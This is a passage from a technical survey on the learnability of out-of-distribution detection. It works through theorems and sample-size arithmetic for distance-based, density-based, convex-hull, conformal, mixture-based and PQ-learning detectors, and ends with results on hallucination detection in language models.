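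Fang and colleagues require a compact input space, so both the ID and OOD data are bounded. They state without proof that far-OOD detection is then learnable if the ID classes themselves are learnable. They add that a nearest-neighbour detector is consistent, meaning that its risk approaches the best possible value as the sample grows. Such a detector flags an input if the distance to its kth nearest training example exceeds a threshold.

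The cell argument gives a proof for a threshold of τ (own derivation). With k = 1, the detector accepts exactly the union of balls. With a larger k, it still flags all OOD data, because no training example lies within τ of them. It also accepts everything in a cell once the cell contains k examples. Any fixed k therefore works, and only the ID support needs to be bounded. But if the user sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID data, the ID error stays at about 5% however large the sample is.

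### How many examples a gap requires

Suppose the ID support lies in a cube of side 1 and τ is 0.1. In two dimensions, a cell with diagonal 0.1 has sides of about 0.071, so 15 cells cover each side of the square and 225 cover all of it. A cell with ID probability p adds to the ID error only if all n examples miss it, so its expected contribution is at most p(1 − p)^n. This is never more than 1/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. With M cells,

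expected ID error ≤ M/(e·n)

With 225 cells, an expected ID error of 1% requires about 8,300 examples. The table compares such figures with the bound in Garov and Chaudhuri's proof, for R = 1 and an ID error of 1% (calculated for this report).

| Dimensions | Cells | Examples needed | Examples by Garov and Chaudhuri's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 370 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 225 | 8,300 | 900,000 |
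| 3 | 5,832 | 215,000 | 63 million |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10²¹ |

Their proof allows for up to (2√d·R/τ)^d cells and uses (M/ε) log(M/ε) examples. It counts about 2^d times as many cells because it covers a cube of side 2R around the first training example. However, any set of diameter R fits into a cube of side R, and the learner does not need to know where that cube is, so the smaller count is enough. Their bound also limits the probability of a large ID error and not just its average, which takes more data. (As printed, the formula gives a failure probability of ε. For a failure probability of δ, the logarithm should contain M/δ.)

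A better proof could not remove the exponential growth with dimension (own derivation). A ten-dimensional cube of side 1 contains 10¹⁰ grid points spaced 1/9 apart, a distance greater than τ. The ID data may occupy any subset of these points, and the OOD data may occupy the rest. By the proof of the no-free-lunch theorem, when α is 0.5, any learner with 3.3 billion examples has an average total risk of at least 0.25 on some domain.

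Real data may be easier than this, because only the cells that contain ID data count. If the ID data lie along a curve of length 10, then 100 pieces of length 0.1 cover the curve in any number of dimensions, and about 3,700 examples are enough (own arithmetic). Fixing the sample size in advance requires a bound on the curve's length, but not knowledge of its shape.

Statisticians use unions of balls to estimate the support of a distribution, a method that the survey *Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets* (2017) traces to Devroye and Wise in 1980. The estimator's error is the largest distance from a point in either the estimate or the true support to the other set. According to *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019), this error shrinks in proportion to (log n/n)^(1/d) for n examples in d dimensions. The rate holds only if the density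 is bounded away from zero on the support and the boundary has no sharp corners. Ignoring constants, the error falls to 0.1 with about 650 examples in two dimensions and 260 billion in ten (own arithmetic). Every ID point is then within τ of a training example, so the far-OOD detector makes no ID errors.

### Smooth densities

Near-OOD data may come closer to the ID data than any fixed distance. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a smoothness assumption on either distribution can replace the gap. A density f is Hölder continuous with constants γ and C if

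|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C·|x − y|^γ

for all points x and y. With γ = 1, C is the steepest slope that the density may have.

Suppose the OOD density is smooth. Because the supports are disjoint, it is zero at every ID point, so at a distance t from the ID support it is at most C·t^γ. OOD data can still lie arbitrarily close to ID data, but few do. On a line with γ = 1 and C = 4, for example, the OOD density is at most 0.2 at a distance of 0.05 from the ID support. At most 0.5% of the OOD data lie within that distance on each side of an ID interval (own arithmetic).

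The learner for smooth OOD data is distance-based. It divides the region around its first example into small cells and accepts every cell that contains at least one training example. An accepted cell may also contain OOD data, but only at a low density. For cells with diagonal t, the OOD error is at most C·t^γ times the accepted volume. The learner can make this bound arbitrarily small by using smaller cells.

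If only the ID density is smooth, this method can fail badly. All the OOD data may sit at a single point just outside the ID support, and one training example in the same cell would make the detector accept all of it. But smoothness also means that the ID density must be low near any OOD point, so a cell of volume v that touches the OOD support has an ID probability of at most C·t^γ·v. Garov and Chaudhuri's density-based learner accepts a cell only if its share of the training sample is at least twice this limit. With enough data, it flags every cell that touches the OOD support, and the other cells it flags contain little ID data in total.

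The density-based learner needs much more data than the distance-based learner because it must estimate how much of the distribution lies in each cell, not just whether the cell is occupied. Suppose the ID support lies in a known interval of length 1, and both errors must be at most 1% with 95% probability. With a gap of 0.1, about 5,300 examples are enough. With γ = 1 and C = 4, the distance-based learner needs about 360,000 examples and the density-based learner about 20 million, by my calculation from the bounds in the proofs.

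As with a fixed gap, detection is uniformly learnable if the learner knows a bound R on the diameter of the ID support, and only non-uniformly learnable otherwise (Theorems 6 and 7). To show that uniform learning fails without R, Garov and Chaudhuri replace the isolated points from the far-OOD case with intervals of length 3 that begin 10 units apart. Even with a maximum slope of 1, the density can put any share of the probability on any of these intervals.

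After its first example, the non-uniform learner draws (2/ε) ln(2/δ) more and measures the largest distance from the first example to any of them. A ball of this radius around the first example contains all but at most ε/2 of the ID data with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The learner then applies the method for bounded supports inside the ball and flags everything outside it as OOD. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, finding the radius takes about 740 examples (own arithmetic), after which the learner can calculate how many more it needs.

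Garov and Chaudhuri describe the Gaussian, beta and exponential distributions as smooth in this sense for suitable parameters, but only some beta distributions are useful here (own derivation). A Gaussian's support is the whole space, so no OOD data can have a disjoint support. The exponential density is discontinuous at zero. A beta density works if both parameters are above 1, because it then falls continuously to zero at both ends.

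Research on support estimation suggests that the density-based learner could be more efficient. *Adaptation to lowest density regions with application to support recovery* (2014) also estimates the support of a Hölder-continuous density by thresholding a density estimate. Its estimator is especially accurate where the density is low, which gives it faster rates than earlier methods of this kind. Accuracy in these regions also matters most for a detector, because ID data may come close to OOD data there.

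Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, use a different notion of smoothness, which does not involve distance. Their learner can also draw samples from a reference distribution. A region with probability r under the reference may contain at most r^(1/q)/σ of the test data, where q and σ are known constants. If the true ID region belongs to a hypothesis space H of finite VC dimension v, detection is then learnable with about

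(v + log(1/δ))/(εσ)^(2q)

examples from each distribution, up to logarithmic factors. The number of dimensions matters only through v. The condition excludes OOD data concentrated in a tiny hole. With q = 1, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, for instance, any region that contains all the OOD data must have a probability of at least 25% under the reference (own arithmetic).

Lee and colleagues also prove that a learner restricted to H can fail in this setting. In the earlier example, both detectors accept the ID region, but one also accepts an empty region and the other an OOD region. A learner that may choose a detector outside H can accept only what both detectors accept, which is exactly the ID region (own derivation). The disadvantage of this approach is that it needs a reference sample that covers the OOD data, whereas Garov and Chaudhuri's learners use ID data alone.

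### Convex ID supports

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the ID support is convex, it contains the convex hull of the training sample, the smallest convex set containing every example. A learner that accepts only points in this hull makes no errors on OOD points, and it needs no constants such as τ or C.

On a line, the hull is the interval from the smallest to the largest training example. With n training examples, its expected ID error is at most 2/(n + 1) for every ID distribution, so 199 examples are enough to keep the expected error to at most 1% (own arithmetic). Detection is therefore uniformly learnable on the line, even without a bound on the diameter.

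In two or more dimensions, the method can reject almost all ID data. Suppose 99% of the ID data are spread evenly around a circle and 1% over its interior. The convex hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at training examples, so its ID error is at least 99%.

Theorem 8 shows that no other learner can solve this problem, because even non-uniform learning is impossible. The proof resembles the one with narrow holes in an interval. A straight line cuts a thin slice off the disc, leaving a region that is still convex, and the OOD data lie at one point of the arc that has been removed. The slice can be as thin as the holes were narrow, so the same lower bound of α(1 − α) follows. (The printed proof moves the ID data from the slice to a point outside the disc, which makes the support non-convex. Spreading them over the rest of the disc repairs this.)

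Garov and Chaudhuri restore non-uniform learnability by requiring the ID distribution to be absolutely continuous, which means that it has a density (Theorem 9). The boundary of a convex set has zero volume, so it then carries no ID probability. Their proof that the hull's ID error goes to zero uses the depth of a point, which is the lowest ID probability of any half-space whose boundary passes through it:

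1. A point lies in the hull if every half-space bounded by a plane through it contains a training example.
2. Half-spaces have a finite VC dimension, d + 1. With n examples, the sample is therefore likely to hit every half-space whose ID probability is above a limit of order (log n)/n.
3. The hull then contains all points whose depth is above this limit.
4. Every interior point of the support has positive depth, and the boundary has no ID probability. As the limit falls to zero, the hull therefore covers nearly all the ID data.

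How quickly this happens depends on how much ID probability lies close to the boundary, and no single rate holds for all distributions. Detection is therefore not uniformly learnable, even with a bound on the diameter (Theorem 10). For example, nearly all the ID data may lie in tiny discs around some corners of a regular polygon, with the OOD data around the other corners. The convex hull of the ID corners does not reach the others, so every division of the corners into ID and OOD is possible. With enough corners, a sample of any fixed size leaves most of them unseen.

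The hull works well when the distribution is not concentrated near the boundary of its support. If the support is convex, the hull is its maximum likelihood estimate and converges at the best possible rate, according to *The wrapping hull and a unified framework for volume estimation* (2017). For ID data spread evenly over a disc, a hull built from 1,000 examples misses about 3.4% of new ID data, and one built from 10,000 misses about 0.7% (our calculation, from the known average number of corners of a random polygon).

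A stronger assumption about the shape of the ID region can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose the region is a box in d dimensions with sides parallel to the axes. The smallest such box around n examples has an expected ID error of at most 2d/(n + 1), because the average ID probability beyond each of its 2d faces is at most 1/(n + 1). In ten dimensions, 1,999 examples are enough for an expected error of at most 1%, compared with 4 × 10¹⁶ for the union of balls (own derivation).

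*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a general rule for such shapes. The ID region must belong to a known class of sets, but the ID data can have any distribution inside it and the OOD data any distribution outside it. The rule accepts the intersection of all sets in the class that contain the sample. Detection is uniformly learnable exactly when the collection of all finite intersections of sets in the class has finite VC dimension, a result the paper traces to Gereb-Graus in 1989.

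Boxes satisfy the rule because an intersection of boxes is also a box. Half-planes violate it, even though their VC dimension is only 3, because their intersections include all convex polygons. Detection is therefore not uniformly learnable even under the assumption that a straight line separates ID from OOD data. For example, the ID data may occupy all but one of many points on a circle, with the OOD data at the remaining point. A straight line can separate any one point from the rest, but the sample does not show which unseen point is OOD.

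The rule assumes that the learner may return any set. If it must return a member of the class, Ben-David and colleagues prove that finite VC dimension and one further condition are together necessary and sufficient. The further condition is that for every η > 0 there is a number M such that, for every sample, M sets in the class contain the sample and no point outside the intersection belongs to more than a fraction η of them. The learner can then choose one of these sets at random. The earlier counterexample to Theorem 11 of Fang and colleagues works this way, because each detector wrongly accepts a different point. The condition is strictly stronger than the rule for learners that may return any set, so the choice of hypothesis space again matters even under realizability.

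The table lists the results of Garov and Chaudhuri. The supports are disjoint in every row, and R is a known bound on the diameter of the ID support.

| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? | Learner: what it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | None |
| Gap greater than τ | Yes | With R | Balls of radius τ around the examples |
| Hölder-continuous OOD density | Yes | With R | Cells with at least one example |
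| Hölder-continuous ID density | Yes | With R | Cells with enough examples |
| Convex ID support, on a line | Yes | Yes | Interval between the extreme examples |
| Convex ID support, two or more dimensions | No | No | None |
| Convex ID support and an ID density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with R | Convex hull of the examples |

### When the constants are wrong

The far-OOD learner needs τ as an input, and the learners for smooth data need γ and C. Each also needs R to fix its sample size in advance. An error in τ is more dangerous than an error in R.

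If the assumed τ is too large, the detector may accept OOD data, and more training data can make this worse. Suppose the ID data are uniform on [0, 1], all OOD data lie at 1.05, and the learner assumes that τ is 0.1. The detector misses all the OOD data once any training example is 0.95 or higher, which has a probability of 40% with 10 examples and 99.4% with 100 (own arithmetic). The ID error goes to zero as the training set grows, so no test on ID data would reveal the problem. If the assumed τ is too small, the detector is still safe but needs more data. In ten dimensions, halving τ multiplies the number of cells by about 1,000.

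If R is too small, the far-OOD learner still makes no OOD errors. It may stop too early and flag more ID data than it should, but it can discover this by testing its detector on fresh ID examples. If R is too large, the learner only collects more data than it needs.

For smooth densities, assuming too large a C is safe but inefficient, while assuming too small a C makes the cells too coarse, so the detector accepts some OOD data as ID. ID data may show that an assumption about the ID density is wrong, for example if the density has a steep edge, but they can't be used to check how smooth the OOD density is.

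The convex hull requires no constants, but the assumption that the ID support is convex may be false. If the ID data form a ring and the OOD data lie in the middle, a learner given a large sample will accept all the OOD data. For images of digits written as lists of pixel values, convexity would mean that the pixel-by-pixel average of any two images belongs to the ID support. The average of a 0 and a 1 is a faint overlay of both, which few people would call a digit.

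A learner that does not know τ could instead let the radius of its balls shrink as the sample grows. *Optimal rates of convergence for persistence diagrams in Topological Data Analysis* (2013) describes the Devroye–Wise estimator, which does this. With a radius of n^(−1/(2d)), for example, both the ID error and the OOD error go to zero on every domain with disjoint supports (own derivation). The radius shrinks slowly enough that the balls keep covering nearly all the ID data, so the ID error goes to zero. The OOD error also goes to zero because every OOD point is some positive distance from the ID support, and the radius eventually falls below that distance.

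This is consistent with the theorem that detection is not even non-uniformly learnable in the separate space, because non-uniform learning also requires determining when to stop collecting examples. If the ID data fill an interval except for a hole of width 0.00001, and all the OOD data lie in the middle of that hole, the radius becomes small enough only after about 40 billion examples (this report's arithmetic). Until then, the detector is likely to accept all the OOD data, and nothing in its training sample indicates that it needs more examples.

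## Guarantees with weaker goals or more information

The guarantees so far are for low error on both ID and OOD data, and they rely on assumptions about where OOD data may lie. Some researchers instead prove weaker guarantees, such as a limit on false alarms only. Others give the learner more than ID examples, such as unlabelled data from deployment or labelled errors.

### Controlling false alarms alone

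A learner can estimate its false alarm rate from ID data, so a promise about false alarms needs no OOD data. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give such a promise for any detector that produces a score. They fit the score s on one part of the ID sample, with lower values meaning "more unusual", and set aside the other n examples for calibration. The conformal p-value of a new input x is

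p(x) = (1 + number of calibration examples with a score of at most s(x)) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 999 calibration examples and the user flags an input when its p-value is at most 0.05, which happens when at most 49 calibration examples have an equal or lower score. If the new input is also ID, it is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that all orderings of the 1,000 inputs are equally likely. Its score is therefore among the lowest 50 with probability 5%, and ties can only reduce the probability that it is flagged. The false alarm rate is at most 5% for any ID distribution in any number of dimensions, however bad the score is.

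The guarantee does not cover detection. A random score satisfies it, and flags 5% of the digits and 5% of the letters. A score that rates letters as more typical than digits also satisfies it, and may flag no letters. The impossibility theorems still apply because they concern the ID error and the OOD error together.

The 5% is also an average over calibration samples. A company that calibrates its detector once and uses it for years has a fixed false alarm rate, which may be above 5%. With 999 calibration examples and a continuous score, about one user in ten has a rate above 5.9%, and with 99 examples, about one in ten has a rate above 8% (own arithmetic). Bates and colleagues therefore construct adjusted p-values that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, are valid at every threshold at once. Such adjustments can reduce the detection rate. For a single threshold,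 a user with 999 examples who wants 90% confidence that the rate is at most 5% must flag an input only when at most 40 examples score as low as it does, instead of 49 (own arithmetic).

Even a low false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector catches 90% of them, it raises 90 correct alarms and, at a false alarm rate of 5%, 495 false ones (own arithmetic). The false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, is then about 85%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can limit this rate to, say, 10%. It sorts the p-values of m test inputs, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.1·k/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values.

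The p-values depend on one another because they share a calibration sample, but Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average. With 999 calibration examples, however, no p-value can be below 0.001, so for 10,000 test inputs the procedure flags either none or at least 100 (own arithmetic).

This dependence makes some standard tests unreliable. Fisher's combination test pools the p-values to check whether a batch contains any OOD data. With a nominal error rate of 5% and three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, it raises a false alarm for about 20.5% of large batches that contain only ID data. This figure approaches 50% as the ratio of test inputs to calibration examples grows.

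Exchangeability fails if the ID data change after calibration, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Researchers have extended conformal p-values to covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes. *ConfHit* (2026), which builds on conformal p-values for generative design, mentions such extensions for single and multiple testing. Its own p-value weights each input and reduces to the formula above when there is one test input and all weights equal 1.

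### Subtracting the ID data from a mixture

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, guarantee a detection rate but not a false alarm rate. This requires a second, unlabelled sample that contains both ID and OOD data, and either the OOD share α of that sample or an upper bound on it. In their example, a survey of freshwater insects, the training set contains only known species, a new catch also contains unknown ones, and biologists may have a reasonable estimate of their share.

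The method starts from an anomaly score, with higher values meaning "more unusual". Let Fᵢₙ(t), Fₒᵤₜ(t) and Fₘᵢₓ(t) be the shares of ID data, OOD data and mixed data that score at most t. The mixture combines the other two:

Fₘᵢₓ(t) = (1 − α) Fᵢₙ(t) + α Fₒᵤₜ(t)

The learner can estimate Fᵢₙ from the ID sample and Fₘᵢₓ from the mixture, and then solve for the part it cannot observe:

Fₒᵤₜ(t) = (Fₘᵢₓ(t) − (1 − α) Fᵢₙ(t)) / α

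Suppose α is 0.1, and 95% of the ID scores and 86% of the mixture scores lie below a threshold. Then Fₒᵤₜ = (0.86 − 0.9 × 0.95)/0.1 = 0.05 at that threshold, so the threshold catches 95% of the OOD data. The learner can calculate this without knowing which inputs in the mixture are OOD. Liu and colleagues' algorithm sets the highest threshold at which the estimated share of missed OOD data is at most a chosen q.

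Dividing by α magnifies errors. If the estimate of Fₘᵢₓ is 0.87 instead of 0.86, the estimated share of missed OOD data rises from 5% to 15%. If it is 0.85, the share is −5%, which is impossible. The number of examples that Liu and colleagues' Theorem 1 requires in each sample therefore grows roughly with 1/α². The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the algorithm misses at most a share q + ε of the OOD data if

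n > ½ ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

For ε = δ = 0.05, this gives about 7,900 examples at α = 0.5, about 315,000 at α = 0.1 and about 35 million at α = 0.01 (own arithmetic).

The guarantee holds however bad the score is, and even when ID and OOD data overlap. Both problems lead to more false alarms, because the algorithm has to lower the threshold until it catches enough OOD data. The method can also use the ID sample to estimate both errors at every threshold, but it can't ensure that any threshold keeps both low.

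An upper bound on α is enough if, at every threshold, the share of ID data below it is at least as large as the share of mixed data below it. A loose bound makes the learner flag more data than necessary. If the learner in the example uses 0.12 for α, it estimates that the threshold misses 20% of the OOD data, when the true figure is 5%, and so lowers the threshold. With the trivial bound of 1, it treats the whole mixture as OOD and flags about 95% of it (own arithmetic).

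The two samples give a lower bound on α but no upper bound (own derivation). Since Fₒᵤₜ cannot be negative, α must be at least 1 − Fₘᵢₓ/Fᵢₙ at every threshold. In the example, this bound is about 9.5%. The data cannot rule out that α is 1, because OOD data might have the same scores as the whole mixture. An upper bound has to come from knowledge of the subject or from inspecting part of the mixture by hand.

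Liu and colleagues tested the method with Isolation Forest, an anomaly detector built from random decision trees. On synthetic data with a target detection rate of 98%, the method detected 71% of the OOD data on average when α was 0.01 and each sample had 100 examples, and 97.8% when α was 0.5 and each sample had 5,000. The theorem requires far more examples than these experiments needed. At α = 0.1, for example, it requires about 860,000 examples to guarantee the detection rate that 95 of 100 runs reached with 10,000.

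On six benchmark datasets with a target of 95%, the false alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. Overestimating α by at most 0.01 raised the detection rate by 1 to 5 percentage points, but also raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

The OOD share may change after training, but the distribution of the OOD data must stay the same. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out adversarial settings. It is also a strong assumption for insect data, since next year's catch may contain a species absent from this year's.

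### Training on the suspicious part of the mixture

The subtraction method improves the threshold of a detector but not its score. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, use the mixture to train a better detector. Their method, SAL (Separate And Learn), has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled ID data and compute its average gradient on them. A gradient describes how the classifier's parameters would have to change to reduce the loss on an input.
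2. Compute the gradient for each input in the mixture, using the label that the classifier predicts, and subtract the average from step 1.
3. Find the direction along which these differences are largest overall, and score each input by its squared length in that direction. Inputs that score above a threshold T become candidate outliers. T can be set so that, for example, 95% of the ID training data score below it.
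4. Train a second classifier to distinguish the labelled ID data from the candidates.

The idea is that a trained classifier already fits ID data well, so the gradients on ID data should be small, while those on OOD inputs should point in other directions. The theory assumes this separation by requiring that, for every classifier with a low enough ID risk, the average gradients on the ID data and on the mixture differ by more than a constant ζ. It also assumes that the loss is smooth and the parameter space is bounded.

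Under these assumptions, the theorems bound the share of ID inputs that become candidates and the share of OOD inputs that do not. Ignoring terms that vanish with more data, the first bound is proportional to the lowest possible ID risk divided by T. The second bound is zero if ζ is at least about 1.01·√α plus a term that depends on that ID risk. The last theorem shows that the final detector's risk is then close to the lowest possible.

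However, the proof of the second bound contains an error. It derives a lower limit on the average score of OOD inputs and uses it to bound the share that score above T. In this second step, it divides T by the highest possible score, M′, but not the average. The bound can therefore fail when M′ is above 1. Suppose α is 0.1, M′ is 100 and every OOD input scores 11. The condition on ζ can then hold, so the theorem implies that the filter finds nearly all OOD inputs at T = 50, but it finds none (own derivation). Du and colleagues measured a gradient difference of 2.49 at α = 0.5, which is possible only if M′ is above 12.

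Dividing the average by M′ as well repairs the step but makes the guarantee very weak. At α = 0.1, the theory's limits on gradients keep the average in the proof below about 5% of M′, so the corrected bound allows the filter to miss about 95% of the OOD data (own derivation). The bound on the final detector's risk depends on this bound and becomes just as weak. A different proof might give a stronger guarantee.

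The experiments do not depend on the proof. Du and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, as ID data. Half of the 50,000 training images were used as labelled data, and the other half went into a mixture in which 10% of the images came from one of five OOD datasets. The table gives the average share of OOD images each method accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of the ID images.

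| Method | Training data | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| KNN+ (distance to the nearest training examples) | ID only | 46.4% |
| ASH (simplifies the network's activations) | ID only | 42.8% |
| Outlier Exposure | ID and mixture | 18.9% |
| WOODS (constrained optimisation) | ID and mixture | 7.8% |
| SAL | ID and mixture | 1.9% |

The methods in the last three rows had an important advantage because their mixture contained images from the same dataset as the OOD test images. When Du and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as ID data and took the OOD part of the mixture from a collection of random images, SAL accepted an average of 7.5% of the OOD images over the five test datasets, compared with 0.7% when the sources matched (averages calculated from their results; the training runs also differed in length). Even with matching sources, SAL did worse when the OOD data resembled the ID data, accepting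 24.5% of the OOD images with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data.

The filter is quite inaccurate. With photographs of textures as OOD data and CIFAR-100 as ID data, it missed 30% of the OOD images and wrongly selected 3.7% of the ID images. At α = 0.1, this means about a third of the candidates were ID images (own arithmetic). The second classifier still accepted only 5.7% of the OOD test images, compared with 36.4% for the filter's score alone.

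### Permission to abstain

So far, accepting an OOD input has counted as an error, but a user may care only whether the system's answers are correct. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) study this goal in *Beyond Perturbations*. They call it PQ learning, where P is the distribution of the training data and Q is the distribution of the test data. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs to be classified, and it rejects all other inputs.

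The true labels come from a function f in a known class C, and f is the same for training and test data. A learner succeeds if, for all distributions P and Q and every f in C, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(x is rejected) + Q(x is accepted and h(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε

The first term is the rejection rate on training-like data, and the second is the rate of wrong answers on test data. The definition sets no limit on rejections of test data, because there may be no safe alternative. If all training data sit at a single point, for example, the learner may have to reject every other input. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the rejection rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set. If P and Q have disjoint supports, this distance is 1 and the bound doesn't limit the rejection rate on Q.

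If the goal is to limit errors on accepted inputs, the learner does not have to identify every OOD input. Suppose a classifier learns to name letters from lower-case examples and then receives capitals as well. A capital O can look exactly like a lower-case o, so no OOD detector can accept one and flag the other. A PQ learner can accept both and answer "o", which is correct if the task is to name the letter regardless of case. A capital A looks different from a lower-case a, and the learner can reject it if its prediction is uncertain.

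Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, trains h on the labelled data. It then searches C for a function that agrees with h on nearly all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the accepted test inputs. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree, and it repeats the search until no such function remains. When the search ends, h makes few errors on the accepted test inputs, because otherwise the true function f, which is also in C, would be such a function and the search would continue.

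If C has VC dimension v, the algorithm reaches an ε of about √(v/n) with n training and n test examples, up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary learning reaches v/n when C contains a function that makes no errors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no PQ learner can improve on the slower rate, √(v/n), in general. For v = 2 and ε = 0.01, n is about 20,000 at the slower rate and 200 at the faster one (own arithmetic, ignoring constants and logarithms).

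The result assumes that some function in C is correct on both training and test data. If the best function is wrong on a fraction η of each, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η. Again ignoring constants, this is 10% when η = 1%.

### Detection with unlabelled test data

PQ learning also gives a guarantee for the original detection problem (own derivation). Suppose there is one ID class, f is 1 on the ID region and 0 elsewhere, and the test data is a mixture with OOD share α. All training labels are then 1. The detector flags an input as OOD if the PQ learner rejects it or labels it 0. Accepted OOD inputs and ID inputs labelled 0 are both wrong answers, while rejected ID inputs count in the first term of the definition. The total risk is therefore at most ε.

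If the hypothesis space has a finite VC dimension and contains a perfect detector for every domain, detection is uniformly learnable from ID data and unlabelled test data. These conditions are not sufficient with ID data alone, as the domains with narrow holes show. Test data can reveal the holes. Suppose all OOD data lie in a hole too narrow for the training sample to reveal, and make up 10% of the test data. One detector in the hypothesis space then agrees with every training example but flags 10% of the test inputs as OOD, and the algorithm uses this discrepancy to reject them.

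Unlike the subtraction method, this approach does not require knowing α. But rare OOD data are still hard to detect, because the OOD error can be as large as ε/α. To keep that error below a fixed level, ε must shrink in proportion to α. The number of examples needed grows with 1/ε², so an OOD share of 1% requires a hundred times as many examples as a share of 10% (own arithmetic).

Goldwasser and colleagues mention lung scans from patients with COVID-19 as an example of test data that are informative as a group. A classifier trained on earlier scans may treat each scan as normal, but a dense cluster of similar scans is suspicious. A detector that examines one input at a time cannot find such a cluster. The drawback is that the learner needs a batch of test data before it can determine which inputs to reject, though a late warning is still useful in some applications.

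They also let an adversary choose the test inputs after seeing h, and prove similar bounds on the errors in that batch. In one experiment with handwritten letters, they found inputs that the classifier got wrong and repeated them many times in the test set. In another, they mixed capital letters into lower-case test data. A variant of their algorithm that uses no training labels was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of the letters it rejected were adversarial or capitals.

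*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) also uses labelled training examples and unlabelled test examples. Its algorithms certify a classifier's performance on the test distribution as a whole, rather than rejecting individual inputs. If 10% of the test inputs are letters that a digit classifier will get wrong, a certificate of 99% accuracy would be false, however well the classifier classifies the digits. A PQ learner could reject the letters and still classify the rest. Certification is more useful for deciding whether to deploy an existing classifier at a new site.

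Klivans and colleagues give efficient algorithms for this task and extend them to cases without a perfect classifier. They also prove that their error guarantees are the best possible up to constant factors.

### Examples of what to flag

The most direct way to add information is to give the learner labelled OOD examples. If they come from the same distribution as the OOD test data, detection becomes ordinary binary classification, which is learnable when the hypothesis class has finite VC dimension.

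Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses such examples to train a classifier to be less confident on outliers. It normally requires a clean auxiliary set of OOD data, but Du and colleagues gave it the mixture in their comparison. This put it at a disadvantage because nine tenths of the supposed outliers were ID images.

The ordinary guarantee no longer applies if the auxiliary data and the OOD test data come from different distributions. A digit reader trained with letters as outliers may still accept musical notes, unless the hypothesis space ties how a detector treats notes to how it treats letters. Suppose one detector accepts digits and notes, and a second accepts only digits. Both flag all letters, so the training data give no reason to prefer the second, however many letters they contain (own derivation).

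*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) compares learning from correct examples only with learning from labelled errors. Hallucinations are false or invented statements in a language model's output. The paper treats the correct outputs as an unknown "language", a set of strings that belongs to a known collection of such sets. A detector has to recognise outputs outside this language.

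Karbasi and colleagues prove that hallucination detection is equivalent to language identification, a classical problem in learning theory, meaning that an algorithm for either problem can be converted into one for the other. In the usual form of language identification, a learner sees the strings of an unknown language one at a time, in any order, and every string eventually appears. The learner guesses the language after each string, and succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. Identification is impossible for most collections of languages when the learner sees only correct strings, so hallucination detection is too.

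A simple collection of languages shows the difficulty (own example, based on the standard argument). One language contains all positive whole numbers, and each of the others leaves out a single number m. A learner that succeeds on the full language must settle on it after seeing finitely many numbers. Some number m is not among them, so the same numbers could have come from the language without m. If the rest of the sequence also comes from that language, it never contradicts the learner's guess, even though the guess is wrong. An adversary can use this repeatedly to make any learner either keep changing its guess forever or settle on a wrong one.

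Labelled errors solve this problem, because the learner can guess the full language until a number is labelled as incorrect, which reveals m. Karbasi and colleagues prove that hallucination detection is possible for every countable collection if the training data also include examples labelled as incorrect. For identification, the usual method is to list all candidate languages and guess the first one that agrees with every label so far. Every wrong candidate differs from the true language on some string, and the learner discards the candidate once that string appears with its label. Only finitely many candidates come before the true one, so the learner eventually settles on it. Without negative examples, this method fails because a candidate that is too large never conflicts with the data, just as a detector that accepts everything never makes an error on ID data.

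Despite this similarity, the result does not carry over directly to PAC learning. Language identification involves no probability distribution, no tolerance ε and no bound on the number of examples. A language learner must eventually get every string right, whereas a PAC learner may be wrong on a small share of the data. But the language learner may make any number of errors first, and it need not detect when it has stopped making them. Garov and Chaudhuri's definition of non-uniform learnability, by contrast, requires the algorithm to determine when to stop collecting examples.

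The positive result is therefore weaker than a PAC guarantee. For example, the collection of all finite sets of whole numbers is countable, so a learner with labelled errors can eventually identify every language in it. But the collection has infinite VC dimension, so no fixed sample size gives a PAC guarantee for all distributions, even with labels (own derivation). Expert labels make hallucination detection possible in this theory, but the theorem does not give the number of labels a detector for a real language model would need.

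## What the theorems say about existing detectors and benchmarks

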